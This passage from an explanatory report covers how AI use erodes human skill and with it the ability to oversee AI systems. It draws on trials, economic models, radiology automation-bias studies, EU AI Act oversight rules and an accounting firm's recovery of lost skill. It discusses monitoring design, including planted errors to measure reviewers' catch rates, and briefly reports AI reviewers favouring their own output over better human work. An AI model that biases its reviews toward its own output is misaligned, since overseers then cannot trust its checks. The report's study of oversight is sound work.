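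Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so largely by bending the rules. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, practised with simulators and recordings of operations, and worked near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning". A hospital that looked only at the trainees who succeeded might have concluded that its training was working.

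The robots moved only as the surgeon directed, so the study applies to AI by analogy. It gives managers a reason to ask, before introducing an AI system, whether the experts will still need their juniors' help. If they won't, someone has to choose to set aside time for the juniors to practice.

### Programmers learning a new library

Newcomers who still do the work may learn less if AI does the difficult part. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could produce correct code for both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and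 finding errors.

The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

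Shen and Tamkin watched every participant's screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they used the AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports the number of people in each group.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had AI write all the code** | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| **Began with questions, then handed over the coding** | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
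| **Had AI find and fix their errors** | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| **Had AI write the code, then asked about it** | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| **Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves** | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, so the table offers ideas to test but doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

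The trial measured what people knew a few minutes after one short task, not months later. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so this was not a trial of beginners. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models, but this probably matters little because even GPT-4o could do both tasks. It is harder to say whether programmers still need to know Trio if AI can write the code. However, Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz around skills that people need to check AI's work, such as spotting errors, and the participants who used AI did worse on it.

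Other studies with weaker designs support the same conclusion. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. They may have differed from the rest in other ways.

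*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It uses a signature in their practice records to study how they practise alongside AI. Users with a stronger signature improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards the signature was associated with better performance without AI. The researchers think this is because qualifying requires real skill, which keeps out people who let AI practise for them. If they are right, a company could protect learning by requiring people to pass a test without AI before promotion, while letting them use AI however they like until then.

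Nobody can yet combine these results into an estimate for whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage logs cover many people but do not record whether they learn. Whether AI helps or harms learning also depends on the setting, since the customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI assistant.

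### A model of novices who pay with their labour

The programmers in the trial learned by themselves, but in many trades newcomers learn by working for somebody more experienced. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2026) models what happens when AI takes over part of the newcomers' work. In his model, people are novices first and experts later. Each expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't do. A novice who works for an expert absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge and is as skilled as that expert in the next period.

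Novices would pay to train with the best experts, but they have no savings, and no lender accepts unwritten know-how as security. They pay instead by accepting lower wages. Wages can't fall below zero, so the best experts cannot charge novices the full value of what they teach.

Skill grows because the best experts each pass theirs on to several novices. Suppose each expert needs n novices, and there are as many novices as experts. Only the best 1/n of experts then have novices, and the whole next generation learns from them. The size of the improvement depends on how rare outstanding experts are. Ide assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of experts with more than z times the minimum skill is z^(−1/θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.25, this share is z^(−4), so one expert in 16 has more than twice the minimum skill. Under this distribution, skill grows by a factor of n^θ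 in each generation.

With four novices per expert, the best quarter of experts teach. The least skilled teacher has 4^0.25 = 1.41 times the minimum skill, and this becomes the minimum for the next generation, so skill grows by 41 per cent per generation. If AI takes over a quarter of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only three novices, and the best third of experts teach. The least skilled teacher then has 3^0.25 = 1.32 times the minimum skill, so skill grows by 32 per cent.

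Output still rises at first. The table uses Ide's formula for output and also assumes that using AI instead of the fourth novice raises each expert's output by 10 per cent. It does not subtract the cost of the AI.

| Generations after AI arrives | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 136 |
| **1** | 141 | 180 |
| **2** | 200 | 236 |
| **3** | 283 | 311 |
| **4** | 400 | 409 |
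| **5** | 566 | 539 |

Most of the initial jump comes from experts who previously had no novices and can now hire those the best experts no longer need. Every novice still has a job, so a government that tracked only the number of entry-level jobs would see no problem. But a quarter of novices now learn from experts who were not good enough to have novices before, and those novices become weaker teachers in turn.

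Ide proves that automation of this kind lowers total welfare only if people care enough about later generations. The best experts have no reason to take later generations into account, because they receive the gains from AI now and cannot collect the future earnings of the novices they turn away.

### When AI lets experts teach more people

Ide also describes a case in which automation speeds up learning. If AI saves experts time as well as replacing novices, each expert might run more projects. In the example, an expert who ran one and a half projects with three novices each would teach 4.5 people, and skill would grow by 46 per cent per generation instead of 41. Novices gain only if the expert runs more than one and a third projects, which requires AI to save a great deal of supervision. If the novices' remaining tasks take up most of the expert's attention, automating the others frees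 little time.

The model also assumes that newcomers learn equally from every routine task. In an extension, Ide allows for some tasks that teach nothing, and automating those does no harm. This is probably the most useful part of the model for an organisation, which can check, before automating junior work, which tasks expose newcomers to an expert's judgement. An analyst at a bank may learn little from copying figures into a spreadsheet, but a lot from hearing a senior colleague explain why one of the figures must be wrong. If AI does the copying, they will need another occasion for that conversation.

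Ide also assumes that novices learn everything their expert knows, no matter how many novices the expert teaches. Ide acknowledges that an expert with fewer novices might teach each of them better. That could offset some of the loss, although it would not help the novices who moved to a weaker expert.

### A model of collapsing shared knowledge

In Ide's model, novices learn automatically by doing their jobs. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead models people who decide how much effort to put into learning. In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a doctor has to know how a disease works and what is happening to this patient.

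People who study their own case also add a little to shared knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare fault, for instance, may post the solution online. People make such contributions only as a by-product of solving their own problems, and get almost no reward for them. When AI starts giving accurate advice about particular cases, people study them less and add less to shared knowledge. Existing knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so without enough new contributions the total shrinks. People then have less shared knowledge to apply to their own cases, which makes studying them less useful, so they make even less effort.

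This spiral ends in total collapse only if people cut their effort very sharply when the reward for learning falls. Economists measure this response as an elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, halving the reward cuts effort to about a quarter. With an elasticity of 5, it cuts effort to about 3 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold for collapse is 4.

When shared knowledge is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the stock falls to a tenth of its level, the effort needed falls to a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to a tenth, so it soon becomes more than enough and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to a thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

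Above an elasticity of 4, the outcome can depend on how much shared knowledge a community starts with. A community that starts above a tipping point keeps most of its knowledge, and one that starts below it loses everything. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its shared knowledge. Below an elasticity of 4, there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge. In the long run, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off.

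MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes the drastic policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild the shared stock of knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI advice. A hospital would find this policy hard to defend to a patient who needed the better advice today. The model also supports a milder remedy, because in the model better sharing of what people learn always improves welfare. An employer could pay staff to write up unusual cases, a contribution that people in the model make without reward.

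### Objections to the two models

The main objection to the collapse model is that it assumes everyone is alike. Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* points out that the model has no older specialists whose main work is to maintain and pass on what a community knows. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population studied keep working and helping younger relatives after their childbearing years. These specialists don't learn in order to solve a case of their own, so AI advice doesn't remove their motive to learn. Adding them to the model gives the shared stock of knowledge a constant inflow, so it can no longer fall to zero.

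The argument's mathematics is correct, and many organisations already have such specialists, such as senior nurses who teach. But somebody has to pay them, and they were once novices. If Ide is right that automation gives novices weaker teachers, there will be fewer good specialists to appoint in thirty years.

The basic versions of both models leave out people who learn for its own sake. In the collapse model, people stop making an effort when the benefit no longer justifies it, and Ide's novices learn only by working for an expert, though an appendix also lets people develop skills independently. Many people take up woodwork, birdwatching or programming without expecting to earn anything. These hobbyists could preserve a good deal of knowledge, particularly of skills they can practise at home. They would do less to preserve skills that need a hospital or a chemical plant, or skills that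 few people are likely to take up as a hobby, such as checking insurance claims.

Another weakness of the collapse model is its division of labour between people and AI. In the basic version, AI provides knowledge about particular cases and only people produce general knowledge. Today's systems provide both, and AI agents have repaired errors in a mathematical proof that human experts wrote. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate new general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although it can still shrink. The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless to people without general knowledge. This seems too strong, because a patient can benefit from taking the right drug without knowing how it works. The assumption is more plausible for a doctor who has to decide whether the advice is right.

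The collapse model therefore doesn't predict that knowledge will vanish, but it does identify a cost that a trial of an AI system would miss. Each user makes better decisions during the trial, and the damage appears only after many users have stopped contributing. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, provides some suggestive evidence of this. Activity there fell as people turned to AI for the same help, though some of the missing questions were probably easy ones that taught nobody anything new.

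### Jobs for junior workers

Ide's model begins with experts needing fewer novices, and some employment data fit this, including two American studies from 2025 that Ide cites. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no similar decline among their senior colleagues. Other researchers have found fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed white-collar jobs, and a similar pattern in the United Kingdom.

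These are declines relative to other firms or occupations, so they do not mean that 9 or 16 per cent of junior jobs disappeared. Both studies controlled for several other economic trends, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to measure.

Other results are mixed. Johnston and Makridis found gains in employment and wages for younger workers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the data behind that finding may not be detailed enough. In Brazil, AI appeared to displace young workers in administrative jobs and help those in production. In Denmark, chatbots spread widely and changed how people organised their tasks, but had little measurable effect on earnings. AI systems have become much more capable since most of these data were collected, so the figures are from an early stage.

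None of this shows that anyone has learned less. Ide notes that the studies do not track where the affected juniors went, which the model depends on. Press reports describe graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. That would fit the model, but the evidence is anecdotal.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that a first job has lasting effects. Economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. In Spain, workers whose first employer was larger later earned more, apparently in part because they developed more skill there. At one large American company, younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

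An organisation that is automating junior work can collect the missing data about its own staff. It can record which experts each junior works with, how often, and on what kind of task, and compare those records with how well the juniors later do the work without AI. If each junior spends fewer hours with the best experts, juniors' skills may be at risk long before a problem appears in the headcount.

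## Overseeing the AI when the practitioners are gone

Juniors who never learn a job may still have to supervise the AI system that does it. Oversight means checking the system's output and having the ability and authority to correct or stop it. A manager or a law can grant the authority, but the ability usually comes from having done the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained more than forty years ago why automation tends to remove that ability.

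### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. The automatic controllers in those plants followed rules that engineers had written, so the argument applies to AI only by analogy. But most of it concerns people rather than machines, and that part carries over well.

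Engineers who think operators are unreliable try to do without them, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators keep the rest, which may be an arbitrary set of jobs that nobody planned. Usually operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Some AI tools also leave people the harder cases. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) note that automated measurements in heart ultrasound need more corrections and take longer when the images are poor.

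Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only been watching a machine may have become a novice again. Such an operator also struggles to interpret odd readings, which could come from the original fault or from a clumsy attempt to correct it.

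Operators have to understand the process as well as control it. They develop this understanding only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. They also recall what they know more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have.

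Whoever takes over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the person has to act on very little information while the process is behaving unusually and demands more skill than normal. Automation therefore leaves people to handle rare, hard cases without the everyday practice that would have prepared them.

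Monitoring an automated system doesn't keep people ready to step in when it fails. In experiments, even highly motivated people could watch a display on which little happened for only about half an hour before their attention failed. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log hardly helps, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

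Supervision is hardest when the computer is better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because an organisation installs a computer for its ability to weigh more factors than a person can, then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are acceptable.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies, and later evidence fits it only in part, since the pilots in NASA's simulator study had kept most of their hand-flying skill. She recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general ways of solving problems. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to step in, but a manager whose system seldom fails is likely to cut the training budget.

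### How experience protects reviewers from the AI's mistakes

People who oversee AI often review its output case by case instead of waiting for a breakdown, so automation bias matters as much as lost skill. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

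Three of the readers were trainees with 6 to 12 months' experience of brain imaging. The AI had marked some places where there was no aneurysm. Without the AI, the trainees rated these places as clearly normal 63 per cent of the time. With its marks, they did so 23 per cent of the time, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Three qualified radiologists went from 60 to 47 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and three specialists in brain imaging stayed at 63 per cent. The AI also helped the trainees find real aneurysms. They found 69 per cent without it and all of them with it.

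In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a period in breast imaging, scored 91 and 89 per cent respectively. Nobody judged the cases without AI, so the experiment can't separate how much the right estimates helped from how much the wrong ones harmed.

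Other experiments differ on how much experience protects people from wrong AI feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. Sánchez describes a much larger effect among 27 radiologists reading breast X-rays. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of X-rays rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

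Reviewers may find it harder to catch what an AI leaves out, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Sánchez also describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they used the AI.

These experiments were small, and most made the AI err far more often than it would in normal use. Rarer mistakes might do less damage in total, but they give reviewers less reason to be suspicious. The specialists who resisted the false alarms probably learned much of their trade without AI. Nobody yet knows whether trainees who have always worked with it will learn to resist false alarms as well after the same number of years.

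### How an error log can improve while harm grows

Organisations often track the quality of an AI system by counting the errors that reviewers catch. In a hypothetical example, an AI handles 10,000 cases and reviewers check all of them. Later, a better version handles another 10,000, but the reviewers have become less skilled.

| | First period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's error rate** | 2% | 1.5% |
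| **Errors the AI makes** | 200 | 150 |
| **Share that reviewers catch** | 60% | 30% |
| **Errors in the log** | 120 | 45 |
| **Errors that get through** | 80 | 105 |

The log has shrunk by more than half, but almost a third more errors now reach patients or customers. A manager who credited some of the change in the log to improvements in the AI would be right, and would be mistaken only in thinking that the whole process had become safer.

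If the AI's error rate is e and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, they log e × c errors per case, and e × (1 − c) get through. If every missed error does the same harm and reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one, harm grows whenever e × (1 − c) rises. In the example, the AI's improvement would have made up for the reviewers' loss of skill only if they had still caught at least 47 per cent of its errors.

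Nobody can tell from the log alone which situation they are in. If the AI erred in 0.75 per cent of cases and reviewers still caught 60 per cent of the errors, the log would also contain 45 errors, but only 30 would get through. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if its indicators are distorted or late. Here the log is the distorted indicator, and managers who rely on it may decide that they need fewer reviewers.

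To learn more, the organisation has to measure the catch rate. It could ask independent experts to recheck a sample of approved cases, but errors in these are rare, about 0.8 per cent in the first period and 1.1 per cent in the later one. Detecting that rise would take about 24,000 rechecked cases from each period, by the formula used earlier for colonoscopies, which is more than the AI handled. Planting known errors among the cases takes far less work, since about 40 in each period would be enough to tell a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 30.

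Planted errors should be few. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Somebody also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before they do harm. The errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, which is easiest if experienced practitioners collect examples before they leave. Planted errors cannot test whether reviewers would notice clues that the records leave out, such as a smell.

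### When missed errors become the correct answers

Missed errors can also corrupt the data that developers use to build and test the next system. Reference labels often come from experts. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) found in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* that such labels can leave out much of what experts do, even when no AI has influenced them.

Researchers spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, evaluate five AI tools. The tools had impressive scores, such as an AUC of 0.989 for one that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. All five did poorly when the hospital tried them. One, which was meant to outline brain tumours, marked irrelevant parts of the brain and missed important parts of the tumour.

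To find an explanation, the managers examined how people had produced the labels. Radiologists normally compare a breast X-ray with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards not doing so as malpractice. But the experts who labelled cases for one breast-cancer tool saw only the current image, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the AI. The labels therefore recorded conclusions that the experts had reached without the practices that normally make such conclusions reliable.

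The managers then realised that their own labels were unreliable too. Experts at the same hospital disagreed about where a tumour ended, and for many diagnoses no independent test could settle who was right. Confirming that a breast X-ray had been correctly read as normal could take a year or more. The hospital went further with three of the tools because their benefits seemed worth the risk, and left the future of the other two unclear. The managers spotted the flaw in the labels because they knew how radiologists work. A hospital that had lost its radiologists would probably have accepted the scores.

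The labels are even less reliable if they come from people reviewing an AI's output, because any error the reviewers miss is recorded as a correct answer. In the invented example, if developers used the reviewed cases to test a flawless new system against the AI that handled them, the new system would lose points wherever reviewers had missed an error, while the old AI would get credit for its mistakes.

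| | First period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers stored as correct** | 80 | 105 |
| **Score of the flawless system** | 99.20% | 98.95% |
| **Score of the AI that handled the cases** | 98.80% | 99.55% |

If a test's answer key is the old AI's output as corrected by reviewers, a flawless system loses a point for every error the reviewers missed, while the old AI loses a point only for each error they caught. When reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors, the old AI therefore scores higher than the flawless system. A new model trained on this answer key will also learn to repeat the missed errors.

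Lebovitz and colleagues warn that AI output may shape the data used to train later tools, though they did not observe this cycle at the hospital. They cite a study of a sales team whose members relied on their own judgement and used a predictive tool only for show. Their use still generated data that trained the tool and made it look legitimate, and the company eventually laid off the whole team.

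Lebovitz and colleagues suggest running experts and AI in parallel so that both can keep learning and managers can compare them, though they concede that this is difficult and expensive. A cheaper version is to have experts label a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer, and to record for every label whether the expert had already seen that answer. Developers can then test new systems only on the independent labels. They can also keep a test set from before the AI was introduced, although it will gradually become outdated as patients and equipment change.

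### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers some uses in employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

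These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates:

- The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education.
- They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.
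- Systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

Cooley explains that providers can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, without new obligations, unless they significantly change its design. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which falls under a separate law. Many of the practices that AI could replace, such as local advice on which seed to plant, are probably outside the high-risk category.

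Articles 14 and 26 rely on competent people being available. Neither requires an organisation to measure how well its staff work without AI, give them time to practise, or train their successors. In 2028 a hospital could comply by appointing radiologists who learned to read scans before AI arrived, and have nobody to replace them when they retire. Hospitals might eventually train new overseers to meet the duty to appoint competent ones, but by then the people who could teach them may have gone.

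The law also used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning an understanding of how AI systems work and their risks. The amendment reworded this duty so that the European Commission and member states now "support and facilitate" it. AI literacy would not replace practical skill anyway. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, but those who received advice with serious errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The training was not enough to prevent this, and the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

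Professional bodies have proposed similar remedies. Bennett and colleagues warn that AI could deskill the people who perform heart scans and say that health professionals should keep the final decision. To counter deskilling, they mainly recommend education in data literacy, AI interpretation and quality assurance. This training would help staff question the software, but staff also need to keep scanning and measuring hearts themselves.

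A legal right to overrule an AI may also mean little in practice. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study felt compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

Regulators still have time to add the missing protection. Lawmakers postponed the rules largely because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Those standards could define competence as a measured level of performance without AI, which would require organisations to keep some staff in practice.

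### When people can check an AI without the craft skill

Bainbridge's argument is most persuasive where checking work takes the same skill as doing it, but some output is much easier to check than to produce. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, as one did in October 2026 for Axiom's version of the classification of finite simple groups, so nobody has to be able to find or even follow the proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, which is a much smaller job. Other tasks with an exact test, such as cutting a metal part to given dimensions, are also easier to check than to do.

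An AI's reading of a medical image is only partly easy to check. A doctor can quickly judge a spot that the AI has marked, but finding anything it missed means searching the whole image, which takes as much skill as reading it without AI. Open-ended advice is harder to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an older language model, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the rest. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept its advice, because checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as reaching one. The trial did not test this explanation.

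Outcomes can replace expert judgement as a check on an AI if they appear soon enough and somebody counts them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors hadn't recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

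Counting outcomes can also show that an AI is safe. A Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. To check whether the AI was causing missed cancers, the researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported group did no worse. The researchers didn't need anyone who could read an image better than the AI, but they had to wait for the cancers to appear and needed radiologists who could still screen the comparison group in the usual way.

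Outcomes are a poor check on the AI when they are rare or slow to appear, or when the treatment changes them, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Another AI could do the checking, and its attention would not fade after half an hour, but whether this works depends on what the two systems have in common. Suppose, in the later period of the invented example, that a second AI catches 80 per cent of the errors visible in the records. If all 150 errors are visible, it misses 30, fewer than the 60 that skilled reviewers would miss. If 60 of the errors come from a clue that nobody records, it can catch only 72 of the other 90, and 78 get through. A second AI is therefore most useful when it has different information from the first. In a chemical plant, for example, it could use gas sensors that record some of what the operators used to smell.

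When two AI systems learned from the same labels, their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right. The models in Epoch AI's trial preferred their own output to better work by people, so an organisation should test an AI reviewer with planted errors, just as it would test a person.

An AI that is better than any expert needs checks other than a review of each answer, which could make results worse because a person who overrules the AI will usually be wrong. In the example, skilled reviewers and the first AI together let through errors in 0.8 per cent of cases. An AI that errs less often than that would do better without reviewers, as long as its error rate stays low. The organisation then has to watch for a sudden change in that rate, because a single fault could affect thousands of cases before anyone notices.

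Some of Bainbridge's engineering advice applies when the practitioners are gone. To limit human error, Bainbridge preferred checking the effects of an action to checking the method, because checks on effects make no assumptions about how someone reached the decision. In the same way, a hospital pharmacy can block any dose above a safe maximum without understanding why the AI chose it. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that a process shut itself down when that is simple and cheap. Bainbridge thought that nobody should build a process if a failure would be too fast for people to handle, its cost would be unacceptable, and no automatic response would be reliable.

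These alternatives depend on a measure of success that does not come from the experts, such as whether a proof passes a computer's check or a patient develops sepsis. If the only evidence that an AI outperforms experts is that it agrees with their labels, it may have learned their conclusions, including their mistakes. In some work, such as judging whether a frightened patient has understood a diagnosis, there may be no better standard than the opinion of experienced people. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts keep the final decision where knowledge is highly uncertain, and an organisation can follow that advice only if it keeps training experts.

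## Recovering knowledge that has been lost

An organisation that stops training experts may later need them. An accounting firm and the American nuclear weapons programme both made well-documented attempts to rebuild a lost ability. Neither case involved AI that learns from data, so both are evidence by analogy. The accounting firm is the closer match because its software had taken over skilled office work before managers withdrew the software.

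### Accountants who had to relearn their work

The firm is based in Northern Europe, has nearly 1,000 employees and does other companies' accounts. Part of this work is tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company writes off over several years. The amount for a given year can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return. In an invented example, a client writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts and €25,000 for tax. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years, or the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

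Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied the effects of accounting software that a firm adopted in 2008. Accountants entered each asset's price and chose a method, and the software calculated the write-offs and filled in the tax forms. One accountant said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all." The tax office had often queried the firm's reports, but these queries almost stopped. When one did arrive, another accountant copied the reply the software had prepared.

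In 2015 managers moved the firm to a single accounting system that lacked these functions. The employee who was supposed to know the old program best left soon afterwards. The others had to do the work in spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how, or everything the program had been doing. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, report that people planning the new system had dismissed one function as a "luxury feature", which turned out to allocate the differences between accounts and tax. Nobody did this by hand, and one accountant recalled that it took a year to notice. Clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures, and the firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the missing sums.

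The firm had used the program for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, and for seven years according to the 2023 paper. Either period was long enough for skills not to be passed on, as well as for them to decay, because one of the accountants had never done the work by hand and had no skill to recover.

### Four feedback loops

To explain the loss, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use feedback loops, in which an effect comes back to strengthen or weaken its own cause.

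| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| **Mindfulness** | Accountants do the burdensome work attentively, their skill slowly grows, and the work becomes easier |
| **Reliance** | The program takes over the burdensome work, which becomes easier at once |
| **Individual skill erosion** | Accountants who rely on the program become complacent and pay less attention. Their skill falls, the work becomes harder to do by hand, and they rely on the program more |
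| **Organisational skill erosion** | The firm's results improve, so managers see no reason to enforce training. Accountants pay even less attention, and their skill falls further |

The reliance loop has the advantage because it brings relief immediately, whereas skill takes time to build. The model adapts the management writer Peter Senge's idea of "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the lasting solution, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping more.

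The firm had only a weak safeguard. The employee who knew the program best attended outside courses and taught the others, who were encouraged but not required to take courses themselves. Nobody tested them. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training because the program would apply any new rule anyway. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations even increased reliance on the program, since staff felt they could look up the reasons if they needed them. Employers who count on an AI system's explanations to keep staff skilled could have the same problem unless they require staff to use the explanations.

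The model is based on 25 interviews with 16 people at one firm, who relied on memory. Only four of them had lost the skill themselves. Accountants who later reviewed the model found it relevant to their own work, but nobody had measured skill before or after.

### How the firm rebuilt the skill

The accountants could still open the old program to see past clients' data. They compared its figures with their own calculations until they could reconstruct its method. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, consulted colleagues in other departments and worked through difficult cases together. Managers ran workshops, sent staff on chamber of commerce courses and this time made attendance compulsory. Staff wrote new manuals as they learned. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

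Using the old figures as an answer key worked because the program had been very reliable. People who relearn a job from an AI system's past output will also learn any mistakes that reviewers missed.

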